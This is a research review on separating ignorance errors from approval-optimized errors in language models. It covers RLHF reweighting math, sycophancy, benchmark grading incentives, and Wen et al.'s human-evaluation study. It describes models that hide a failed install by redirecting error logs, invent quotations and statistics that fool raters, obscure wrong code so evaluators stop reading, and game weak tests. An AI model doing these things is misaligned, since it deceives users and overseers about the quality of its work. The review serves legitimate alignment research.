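# Telling apart approval-optimized errors and ignorance errors in language model outputs

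## Two causes of a wrong answer and the signs proposed to separate them

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false text, and researchers offer two broad explanations. An ignorance error occurs because the model lacks the knowledge or skill to answer correctly. An approval-optimized error is a wrong output that training made more likely because raters, the people whose judgements developers use to train or evaluate the model, scored it well. Developers can address a missing fact by giving the model somewhere to look it up or training it to abstain, but if training rewarded pleasing mistakes, they need better raters or a different reward. Researchers are therefore interested in markers, which are observable features of an answer or a conversation that might indicate which kind of error has occurred.

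Suppose a user asks two assistants when the computer scientist Adam Kalai completed his doctorate. One suggests 2003 but says it is unsure. The other cites a dissertation by title, university and year, and adds a summary of the chapters when the user expresses doubt. Both are wrong, since the dissertation dates from 2001. Real models have given answers like the second one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the dissertation's title. DeepSeek's model answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and dated it to Harvard in 2005, Meta's Llama gave a different title from MIT in 2007, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a third title, dated 2002. None had the right title or year.

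A model can produce a well-formed citation with no fact behind it, so the second assistant's answer does not show that it knew better and bluffed. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The variation suggests that the model had no date to recall, yet it hedged none of its answers. Research on model internals points to one way this could happen. Ferrando and three co-authors (2024) found internal signals that track whether a model recognises a person or film as one it can recall facts about, and by adjusting those signals they made models refuse questions about entities the models did recognise. Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a related pattern in the company's assistant, Claude, which declines to speculate by default and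 answers only when something inhibits the refusal. If a familiar name is enough to inhibit the refusal, the model will answer even when it lacks the particular fact.

### How training shapes a wrong answer

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus by minimising the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a passage x from the corpus. The result is a base model, whose outputs no rater has yet scored.

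Base models make mistakes even if every sentence in the corpus is true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by relating generation to an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. A model's own probabilities can be used to sort statements, and the rate at which the model generates errors is, up to small correction terms, at least twice the rate at which it missorts. Arbitrary facts can't be sorted reliably because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Invented citations fit this account less well. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. The false dissertation therefore needs another explanation,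 which could just as easily be a weak model as a bad reward.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This stage teaches facts and manners, but it also teaches the model what to do when it doesn't know a fact. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, without using any rater scores. When every example had the true answer, even for questions the base model could not handle, the fine-tuned model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers relabelled only the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply instead.

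The next stage is preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to predict their choices. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score the reward model must learn and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high r. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model to the same kind of pairs without training a separate reward model.

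Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as comparing a final number or running a program against tests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training stages are all public. Despite its name, their RLVR stage also covers general chat, where no program can determine whether an answer is right.

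The rater is also not always a person. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other language models. The conversational version was trained on about 260,000 preference pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model. The order of training stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and then RLVR for the earlier OLMo 2, but SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage for the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. A change between a base model and its finished assistant can therefore come from several sources, only some of which involve anyone's approval.

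### Where the rater's blind spot enters

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the blind spot. Let G(s) be the true value of a model's behavior s. The rater sees only part of s, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behavior has the higher expected value under that belief. The training procedure treats these choices as evidence about G, but it recovers G_obs(s), the value that s appears to have to the rater. In the paper's example, an agent tries to install software, fails, and redirects the error message so that the log stays clean. A rater who reads only the log, and is not suspicious enough of a clean one, prefers the concealed failure to the visible one. The paper shows that DPO has the same problem because it fits the same judgements.

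In question answering, the part hidden from the rater is usually the fact itself. A rater with three minutes and no way to look up sources will score a real reference and a convincing false one about equally, and a model needs no knowledge to produce the false one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are ordinarily lumped together as "reward": R*, true correctness; R^human, the verdict of a person working under a time limit; and R^train, the score that training maximises. In the paper's programming task, R* is whether a program passes every available test, R^human is an evaluator's verdict after at most ten minutes, and R^train depends only on whether the program passes the two simplest tests.

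Training directly optimizes only R^train. Whether it also raises R^human depends on whether people share the weakness the model has learned to exploit, and often they do not. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier summarisation system that earned high automatic scores for barely readable text. An output can therefore result from a flawed model of the raters and still fool nobody. We should expect approval-optimized errors to look good to people only where R^train and R^human err in the same direction.

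### A counterfactual definition

An approval-optimized error is one that would have been less likely if the rater had been able to check the model's answers during training. Take a wrong output y to a question x. Let p(y|x) be the probability of y after the actual training, and p_c(y|x) its probability after training that is identical except that the rater can verify every answer. The output is an approval-optimized error to the extent that p(y|x) exceeds p_c(y|x). It is an ignorance error if the model lacks what it would need to answer correctly. An error can be both. Lang and colleagues similarly compare a model trained on appearances with a reference model that is optimal for the true value.

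For a finished commercial model, nobody can observe p_c, because that would take a second training run with different raters. Experimenters can approximate it with a reward intervention, which changes the reward and holds the rest of the training fixed. Wen and colleagues did this by training on correctness itself, and found that the wrong outputs misled people far less often. Even then, the result describes a tendency across many outputs and does not establish the origin of any single one.

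The definition also excludes wrong guesses that a model learns to make because the scoring rule gives no credit for abstaining. If a flawless checker gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from a guess and nothing from abstaining, so training favours the guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks score answers in this all-or-nothing way. Guesses learned this way may be specific, unhedged and wrong nine times in ten, but no rater mistook a wrong one for the truth. Since the checker already makes no mistakes, the way to reduce the incentive to guess is to give partial credit for abstaining.

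### Knowledge and reward as separate questions

Since missing knowledge and misplaced approval can each be present or absent, there are four combinations.

| | Approval did not make this error likelier | Approval made this error likelier |
|---|---|---|
| **The model had the knowledge** | A model names Greenland's national animal correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another | A model that can verify that a claim is false goes along with a user who asserts it |
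| **The model lacked the knowledge** | A base model supplies a wrong date for a birthday that its corpus mentions once or never | A model invents details about an obscure person, and a reward model that cannot check them scores them highly |

The Greenland case comes from *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024). Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "polar bear" under a neutral prompt but switched to the wrong answer, "Arctic fox", under a prompt that asked for entirely factual answers. The researchers list the model under the name of its base version, which would rule out any influence from raters. A model can therefore get a question wrong for reasons unrelated to approval even when it is able to answer correctly, so showing that it knows the answer does not prove that a bad reward caused the error.

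For the compliant model, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares how often models object to a false claim when asked to verify it and when the same sort of claim appears in a request for information. Many object less often in the second case, and less still if the user attributes the claim to a textbook instead of a friend. The comparison does not include the models' training rewards, so placing the compliant model in the right-hand column depends on separate evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews this preference as one of the accepted sources of hallucination.

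The last combination, ignorance together with a reward for the error, causes most of the difficulty. A truthful rater could not have given the model the missing knowledge, but could have changed how it responded without that knowledge. Kang and colleagues showed how directly reward controls this response. They trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning on four-option exam questions, with a fifth option for abstaining. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version, but none in the other. Blind guessing among four options earns an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than abstaining in the first version and worse in the second. As the questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained, even though they had the same pretraining and therefore largely the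 same gaps in their knowledge.

The scoring in that experiment was accurate, so it shows that reward can shape ignorance errors without any false approval. In a further experiment, the same group trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct, using only true examples on unfamiliar topics. Given new unfamiliar claims, these models drifted towards approving everything, while models whose unfamiliar examples were all false drifted towards rejecting everything. If a reward model that approves unfamiliar claims were used to train an assistant to write biographies, it would reward invented birthplaces and prizes whenever the subject was obscure enough. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model built to avoid such overestimates led to more factual long answers. An invented prize in one of those biographies is both an ignorance error and an approval-optimized error, so it can't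 be classified as only one of them.

### The four markers

Under the proposed diagnosis, an approval-optimized error is supposed to have four signs. The model states the claim confidently, without hedges such as "I think" or "possibly", and gives a persuasive justification, such as a chain of reasons, a quotation or a statistic. The claim is plausible to non-experts, though someone with the relevant training and enough time would reject it. When a user objects, the model defends or restates the claim. An ignorance error should instead be hedged or look random, with different answers on repeated attempts.

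Several of the cases above fit this scheme badly. The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 were random but unhedged. Errors from ignorance can also be consistent. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on exam questions in which the correct option for every unfamiliar item was B or C, its answers to new unfamiliar questions settled on B and C. Someone who saw only the outputs might well take this stable preference for a learned strategy, but it was the best blind guess that the training examples supported. Hedging also depends on training, as the "I don't know" labels showed. Resistance to correction has a different weakness, since raters who like agreement would seem to reward a model for giving way.

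### Why comparing subjects does not settle the matter

An easier test is to compare subjects that raters can check, such as arithmetic, with subjects they struggle to check, such as medieval history or specialist medicine. If the markers cluster in the second group, optimizing for approval may be the cause.

Subjects differ in many ways besides their raters. Specialist facts appear less often in the training text, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work in which false continuations become more probable than true ones when the correct facts are rare or inconsistently worded. Specialist questions also tend to be harder. Either difference would produce more wrong answers where raters are weak, even if no rater had ever scored the model. A model that guesses fluently when it lacks a fact would also make more confident errors in those subjects.

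Developers' priorities also affect where models improve. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says models improve fastest in areas such as programming because automatic tests make these areas suitable for reinforcement learning and their commercial value draws the largest share of developers' effort. Results from Ettinger and colleagues show how uneven progress can be. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 96.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 49.2 for the earlier OLMo 2 Instruct of the same size. On PopQA, which asks short factual questions, many about obscure people, places and works, the score fell from 37.2 to 30.9.

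PopQA poses a different problem for the quick test. Its answers are short, and a rater with a search engine could confirm most of them in a minute, yet the model gets more than two thirds wrong. The rarity of the facts is a better explanation for these errors than weak raters.

Matching subjects on difficulty and on how often their facts occur in the corpus would help, and a release as open as Olmo 3 makes it possible to count those occurrences. The subjects would still differ in the type of reward and the effort spent. A cleaner comparison would use one subject, one base model, and the same questions, and vary only how much the raters can check.

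## What theory predicts about each marker

The objective that developers use in RLHF provides part of a prediction for an experiment that varies only how much raters can check. Developers train a model to earn a high reward, but they also penalise it for drifting from the model they started with.

### How approval reweights answers

Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to question x, and p(y|x) the probability after training. Training looks for the p that maximises the average reward minus β × KL(p‖p₀). The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price of drifting. The best possible p is

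p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) is short. Call the right-hand side p*. For any p, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(p‖p*). Only the second term depends on p, and it vanishes when p = p*, so no other choice does as well. The formula is older than chatbots: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

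Suppose a hypothetical starting model answers a question correctly with probability 0.40, gives a plausible, confident wrong answer with probability 0.20, and gives a hedged wrong answer with probability 0.40. Raters can't tell the confident error from the correct answer, so both earn a reward of 1, and the hedged error earns 0. Under the usual model of pairwise choices, these raters pick either unhedged answer over the hedged one about 73% of the time, a fairly mild preference. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e² ≈ 7.39. The weights become 2.96, 1.48 and 0.40, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.61 for the correct answer, 0.31 for the confident error and 0.08 for the hedged error.

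Total error falls from 60% to 39%, so a developer who tracks accuracy would see a clear improvement. But confident errors become more common, and their share of all errors rises from a third to about 79%. Other rewards give very different results with the same starting model and the same β.

| Raters' behaviour (rewards for correct, confident error, hedged error) | Correct | Confident error | Hedged error | Confident share of errors |
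|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Miss the confident error and mark down hedges (1, 1, 0) | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 79% |
| Verify every answer (1, 0, 0) | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 33% |
| Cannot check and ignore hedges (1, 1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Cannot check and prefer hedges (0, 0, 1) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 6% |

Raters who verify everything do not change the ratio of confident to hedged errors, because they score both equally and the formula preserves the ratio between answers with equal rewards. The counterfactual definition compares an error's probability under the fallible raters with its probability under these verifying raters. The confident error has probability 0.31 under the fallible raters and 0.06 under the verifying ones, so approval accounts for about 0.25 of that 0.31. The hedged error is slightly less likely under the fallible raters,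 so it is not approval-optimized.

As β shrinks towards zero, optimization gets stronger and the fallible raters' model approaches two thirds correct answers and one third confident errors, with no hedged errors. The ratio of correct answers to confident errors stays 2:1 at every β because the reward is the same for both.

The formula describes an ideal case. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that real reward models learn from finite comparisons and that real training only approximates the optimum. The formula also lets training set the probabilities for each question separately, whereas a real model shares its parameters across questions, so training on one subject may affect its answers on another. The reward multiplies existing probabilities, so it can make a confident falsehood more common but can't introduce one that the starting model would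 never produce.

### Plausibility, confidence and justification

Theory directly predicts that approval-optimized errors will seem plausible to raters. Errors that raters spot get less reward than correct answers, so training makes them rarer relative to correct answers. This doesn't happen to errors that raters miss, so those make up a larger share of the errors that remain. If the raters in the example approve every confident error and no hedged one, their false approval rate (the share of wrong outputs they judge correct) rises from 33% to 79%, even though they have become no worse at judging.

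Approval-optimized errors should look plausible to people with the same level of expertise as the raters who supplied the rewards.

Predicting how approval training affects the confidence of errors requires an extra assumption about how raters respond to hedges. In the table, raters who ignore hedges leave the confident share of errors at 33%, while raters who prefer hedges cut it to 6%. The second group also seriously reduces accuracy, because it cannot check anything and rewards doubt wherever it appears. So a finding that approval training makes errors more confident would reflect what those raters liked as well as what they could not check.

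Even when raters reward confidence, a single confident error is modest evidence of its origin. In the example, a randomly chosen error has a 33% chance of sounding confident if it comes from the starting model and a 79% chance if it comes from the model trained by the fallible raters. Someone who initially thinks the two sources equally likely should, after seeing a confident error, put the probability of approval training at 0.79/(0.79 + 0.33), or about 70%. If they attributed every such error to approval training, they would be wrong about 30% of the time, even though the example was built to favour the marker.

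Persuasive justifications work the same way. Suppose that a quarter of the confident errors include reasons, and that raters give those a reward of 1.5 instead of 1. At β = 0.5, the extra half point multiplies the ratio of justified to bare errors by e, from 1:3 to about 0.9:1. If raters check the reasons, find them false and deduct reward instead, justified errors become rarer. Raters who like reasons will probably like them in correct answers too, so a long justification would be evidence that a model was trained on such preferences, but not that the answer is wrong.

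Lang and colleagues prove a related result for raters who see only part of what a model does. If the model that looks best to these raters is worse than the truly best model, it must show at least one of two behaviours. In "deceptive inflation", it leads raters to overestimate its performance more than the best model would. In "overjustification", it performs worse in order to make a good impression. In their software-installation example, hiding error messages is deceptive inflation, and cluttering the log with needless detail is overjustification.

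An invented statistic that supports a false claim counts as inflation, although it resembles a justification. Overjustification in the technical sense can accompany sound work. The theorem guarantees only that one of the two behaviours will occur, and a model could meet that condition by stating falsehoods without supporting arguments. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an argument with every approval-optimized error.

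The result also depends on what raters believe about the model. Lang and colleagues consider a rater who knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly about it. That rater would correctly estimate the model's average value, leaving the model no error to exploit. They call the case unrealistic, but it suggests that raters who learned how often a model's confident claims were false would reward confidence less.

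### Resistance to correction

If raters score single replies, the model gets no reward for anything it writes after an objection. A confident manner might carry over into the next turn, but the formula does not imply this, and it would be a guess about how models generalise.

Rewards on whole conversations do cover the model's response to an objection, and they could train the model either to defend its answer or to concede. A concession exposes the earlier answer as wrong, so a rater who cannot check the facts might prefer a conversation in which the model holds its ground. A rater might also find agreement pleasant or polite. Shapira and his co-authors study sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when the view is wrong, and work out when the preference for agreement is stronger.

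Let a be the share of replies that agree with a user's false belief before training. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies, and M₀ the same average over the correcting ones. From the reweighting formula, Shapira and colleagues derive

change in agreement = a(1 − a)(M₁ − M₀) / Z.

Agreement therefore grows exactly when M₁ exceeds M₀. If every agreeing reply scores half a point more than every correcting one and β = 0.5, a model that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree about 54% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. The difference comes from the factor a(1 − a), which is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the user and largest when it is equally likely to agree or correct. A biased reward can thus do the most harm where the model's knowledge is unreliable, which is also where ignorance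 errors arise.

Exponential averages are sensitive to extremes, so under strong optimization a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can determine whether agreement grows. When β is large and training changes the model only slightly, agreement grows if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting replies.

Shapira and colleagues show that, if the reward model can match raters' choices exactly, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting replies has the same sign as the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply. This average is taken over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply. Raters can therefore favour agreement in most pairs while correcting replies still get the higher average reward. For example, raters might choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because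 the agreeing reply there is absurd. The average log-odds are then (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10 ≈ −0.09, so correcting replies get a slightly higher average reward.

Raters may favour agreement because they prefer replies that sound more supportive, or because they hold the same misconception as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that if the second reason matters much, asking people to rate replies to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic models than asking someone else to rate them.

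They did test whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average in roughly 30–40% of cases. They then drew several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, a simple way of optimizing without retraining. Drawing more replies made the chosen one more sycophantic on questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. The test supports the mechanism, but the 30–40% figure may not hold for replies a model would write without such instructions, because the researchers had told a model to agree or correct.

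Their measure counts agreement with users who are wrong, whereas the proposed marker applies when the model is wrong and the user objects. A general reward for agreement would affect both situations, and would make an approval-trained model quicker to drop a false claim. Such a model could easily give up its approval-optimized errors when challenged, although the marker predicts that it would defend them. How models actually respond to challenges is a separate empirical question.

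### Confident guesses without a human rater

Kalai and colleagues instead attribute confident errors to all-or-nothing grading, which gives even a poor guess a higher expected score than an abstention. They compare models to students who bluff on exams, and observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when an honest answer would be "Sometime in autumn".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. For t = 0.75, the deduction is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint misprints this as 2.) If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3, which is above zero only if q is above 0.75. At q = 0.6, the model would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. Without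 the deduction, it would gain 0.6 points on average and should answer.

The explanation holds even if developers never train directly on benchmark questions. Developers use scores throughout their work to choose data, architectures and algorithms, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later, peer-reviewed version of the argument. As an example, the paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

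The same article reports an experiment with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had each model answer a SimpleQA question twice and abstain if its two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy (from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5), so a developer judged on accuracy would have reason to reject it. When the instructions offered half credit for abstaining, the same procedure raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 on an equivalent scale, where an error loses one point and an abstention earns nothing. Without the procedure, and with 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, all four models scored below zero on the corresponding scales, so each would have scored higher by always abstaining.

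Models evidently keep guessing even when the instructions make abstaining the better choice. They could have learned this habit from all-or-nothing grading or from human approval, or they may be unable to judge how likely they are to be right. The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a useful fix, but it can't show that those scores caused the guessing, because the researchers didn't retrain any models.

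The account predicts that a model will give an answer, but not necessarily a confident one. A grader that looks only for the right date will accept "possibly 2003" as readily as "2003", so tone should change only if graders mark hedged answers down. The model also has no incentive to give reasons if the grader ignores them, or to resist correction if the test ends after one reply.

The two explanations merge when a grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability f. A guess that is right with probability q then wins approval with probability q + (1 − q)f. With q = 0.10 and a faultless grader, a model facing the three-point deduction expects 4 × 0.10 − 3 = −2.6 points from guessing and should abstain. If the grader accepts 80% of wrong answers, the guess wins approval 82% of the time and earns an average of 4 × 0.82 − 3 = 0.28 points. The deduction no longer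 deters guessing, because a guess now needs only a 75% chance of being accepted, whether or not it is correct. Kalai and colleagues found that language models grade four of the ten benchmarks they examined, and warn that such graders may sometimes accept a bluff.

### What text prediction produces on its own

Both explanations start from a model that already makes plausible errors. According to the 2026 article, next-word prediction "optimizes plausibility, not correctness". A base model that has never seen a person's birthday will still usually give a valid date, because it has learned the format of birthdays. An error's plausibility alone is therefore weak evidence of whether any rater was involved.

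Tone has a similar problem. Obituaries and reference works usually give dates of birth without qualification, and a model that imitates them will tend to do the same whether or not it has the right date. Adding honest "I don't know" replies to the corpus would not fix this, because a model can learn how often writers admit ignorance without learning when it is ignorant itself. The lower bound on errors that Kalai and colleagues prove holds even if the corpus contains many such replies.

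Whether an error from text prediction looks random depends on its source. Wrong answers about facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, should be scattered. Common misconceptions should produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, because they recur in the corpus. That answer will also look plausible to non-experts, many of whom believe it. It may come with arguments, since people who hold a false belief often write in its defence. Such an error could therefore display three of the four markers before any rater had scored the model. Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces some of these errors, including conspiracy theories. Raters who share a misconception would instead reinforce it.

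Other errors come from a poor fit between the model and the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told to reply with just a number. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models breaking text into chunks larger than letters. The wrong answers fall in a narrow range, so they do not look very random, but anyone who counts the letters will see they are wrong. On an approval account, careful raters should therefore make this error less common.

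Whether a model repeats the same wrong answer is a poor guide to the cause of the error. All-or-nothing grading favours the most likely answer, so it encourages a model to settle on one guess when that guess is more likely than the others, but gives it no reason to settle when all guesses are equally likely. Optimizing for approval makes a wrong answer more consistent if raters prefer it to other wrong answers. If raters like several wrong answers equally, the formula preserves the ratios between those answers' probabilities, and the model will keep giving different wrong answers, all of them confident.

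| Marker | Optimization for raters' approval | Grading that gives nothing for abstaining | Text prediction alone | Where the predictions meet or part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | More common if raters pay for it, rarer if they prefer hedges | More answers in place of abstentions; a firmer tone only if graders mark hedges down | Follows the wording of the corpus | All three allow confident errors. Only under approval should tone follow raters' tastes |
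| Persuasive justification | More common if raters value reasons they cannot check | No change if the grader looks only at the final answer | Appears where the corpus supplies arguments, as with misconceptions | An increase when raters reward reasons would favour approval |
| Plausibility to non-experts | Expected if the raters are non-experts; errors they can spot become rarer | Plausible guesses, with no added pull towards errors that fool non-experts | Plausible guesses, plus misconceptions that non-experts share | All three predict plausible errors. Only approval ties them to what raters cannot check |
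| Resistance to correction | No prediction from rewards on single replies; rewards on conversations may favour giving way | No prediction from tests that end after one reply | Follows how people in the corpus answer objections | No account predicts resistance as a general rule |
| Different answers on repeated attempts | Less variation only if raters prefer one error to the others | Less variation if one guess is likelier than the rest | Variation for facts without a pattern, repetition for misconceptions | Any of the three can produce either result |

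## The main before-and-after experiment with human raters, and the challenge to it

A direct way to test the approval account is to train a model on approval and then ask people to judge its mistakes. Wen and colleagues did this for two tasks and concluded that ordinary RLHF made their models better at misleading people but no more accurate. They called the effect "U-Sophistry", short for "unintended sophistry", because earlier researchers had mostly studied models prompted or trained to deceive. Other researchers later examined the code and questioned whether the training had been ordinary.

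### Two tasks and three training rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Three to five readers with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options: the right answer and the wrong answer that had received the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

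For the reading task, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For the programming task, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 7B on about 2,100 reference solutions. They then used reinforcement learning to increase each model's reward.

They trained two versions of the reading model, each with its own reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments, collected in an earlier study of AI debate. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users give two models the same prompt and pick the better reply.

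There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues based the reward on only the two easiest tests, the ones that the most programs from the starting model passed. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Actual correctness had a lower correlation with people's verdicts, at 0.49.

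### How people judged the outputs

Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, judged the reading answers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and an interface where they could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had first hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly or cheated in a training phase, including reading judges who agreed with whatever the model argued.

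The evaluators did not know which version of a model had produced an output. They never saw the same question twice, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that each output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Otherwise, training could have changed the rate just by changing which questions the model got wrong. The reading task had only two options per question, so on these questions the model's wrong answer was the same before and after RLHF. Any change in approval on that task therefore has to come from the argument, apart from chance differences between evaluators. Each comparison used 250 questions, and the model got about 100 of them wrong both times.

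### How often people approved wrong answers

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

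Correctness barely changed in any of the three comparisons, so the extra approval went mostly to wrong outputs. An evaluator errs by approving a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. If correctness stays constant, the increase in approved wrong outputs, as a share of all outputs, is therefore half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in evaluators' errors. For the task-specific reward model, this is (6.0 + 15.6)/2 = 10.8 points. Total approval rose by only 6.0 points, so approvals of correct outputs must have fallen by 4.8 points. Those evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. For the general reward model, approved wrong outputs account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval, and in programming they account for essentially the whole rise.

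Error rates went up for 71% of the evaluators in the task-specific comparison, 76% in the general one and nine of the ten in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. The programming increase is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evaluators also didn't try less hard. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, while programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

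Wen and colleagues trained the control models on correctness itself and had people judge those models' outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose far less.

For programming, this experiment isolates the effect of the reward fairly well, because both rewards depend only on tests and differ in how many a program must pass. The reading version is harder to interpret because the correctness reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not reward better arguments. The model's explanations stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often picked "unsure", which does not count as approval. Training with a rater who could verify the answer and also enjoyed a good argument might have produced more persuasive errors than this control did.

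### What the misleading errors looked like

In the reading task, the starting model and the trained model both produced invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both models selected the option that publishers would gain funds. The starting model gave a general argument that publishers would have more money to invest. The trained model gave what looked like quotations from the passage, including an estimate that open access would raise Australia's GDP by $25.8 million a year, or 0.03%. The evaluator agreed and mentioned the statistics as a reason. The two figures are incompatible, because together they imply an economy of $86 billion, less than a tenth of Australia's actual size, but few people would work that out in three minutes.

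The trained model also argued for one option throughout, whereas the starting model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which evaluators noticed at once. The trained model's faulty reasoning was harder to spot too. On another question about open-access journals, it gave a chain of "since" clauses in which one step did not follow from the one before, and the evaluator credited it with "reasonable logic".

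The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of, usually three to five, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, against 58.3% for the starting model's. But the starting model had put the faulty logic in a separate function, where the evaluator could find it, while the trained model had buried its logic in nested loops and conditions. The evaluator gave up reading the trained model's code, relied on tests, and approved the program.

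The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first. On a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, the starting model's program looked at the two previous customers without checking that they existed. The trained model's program avoided that mistake but was still wrong.

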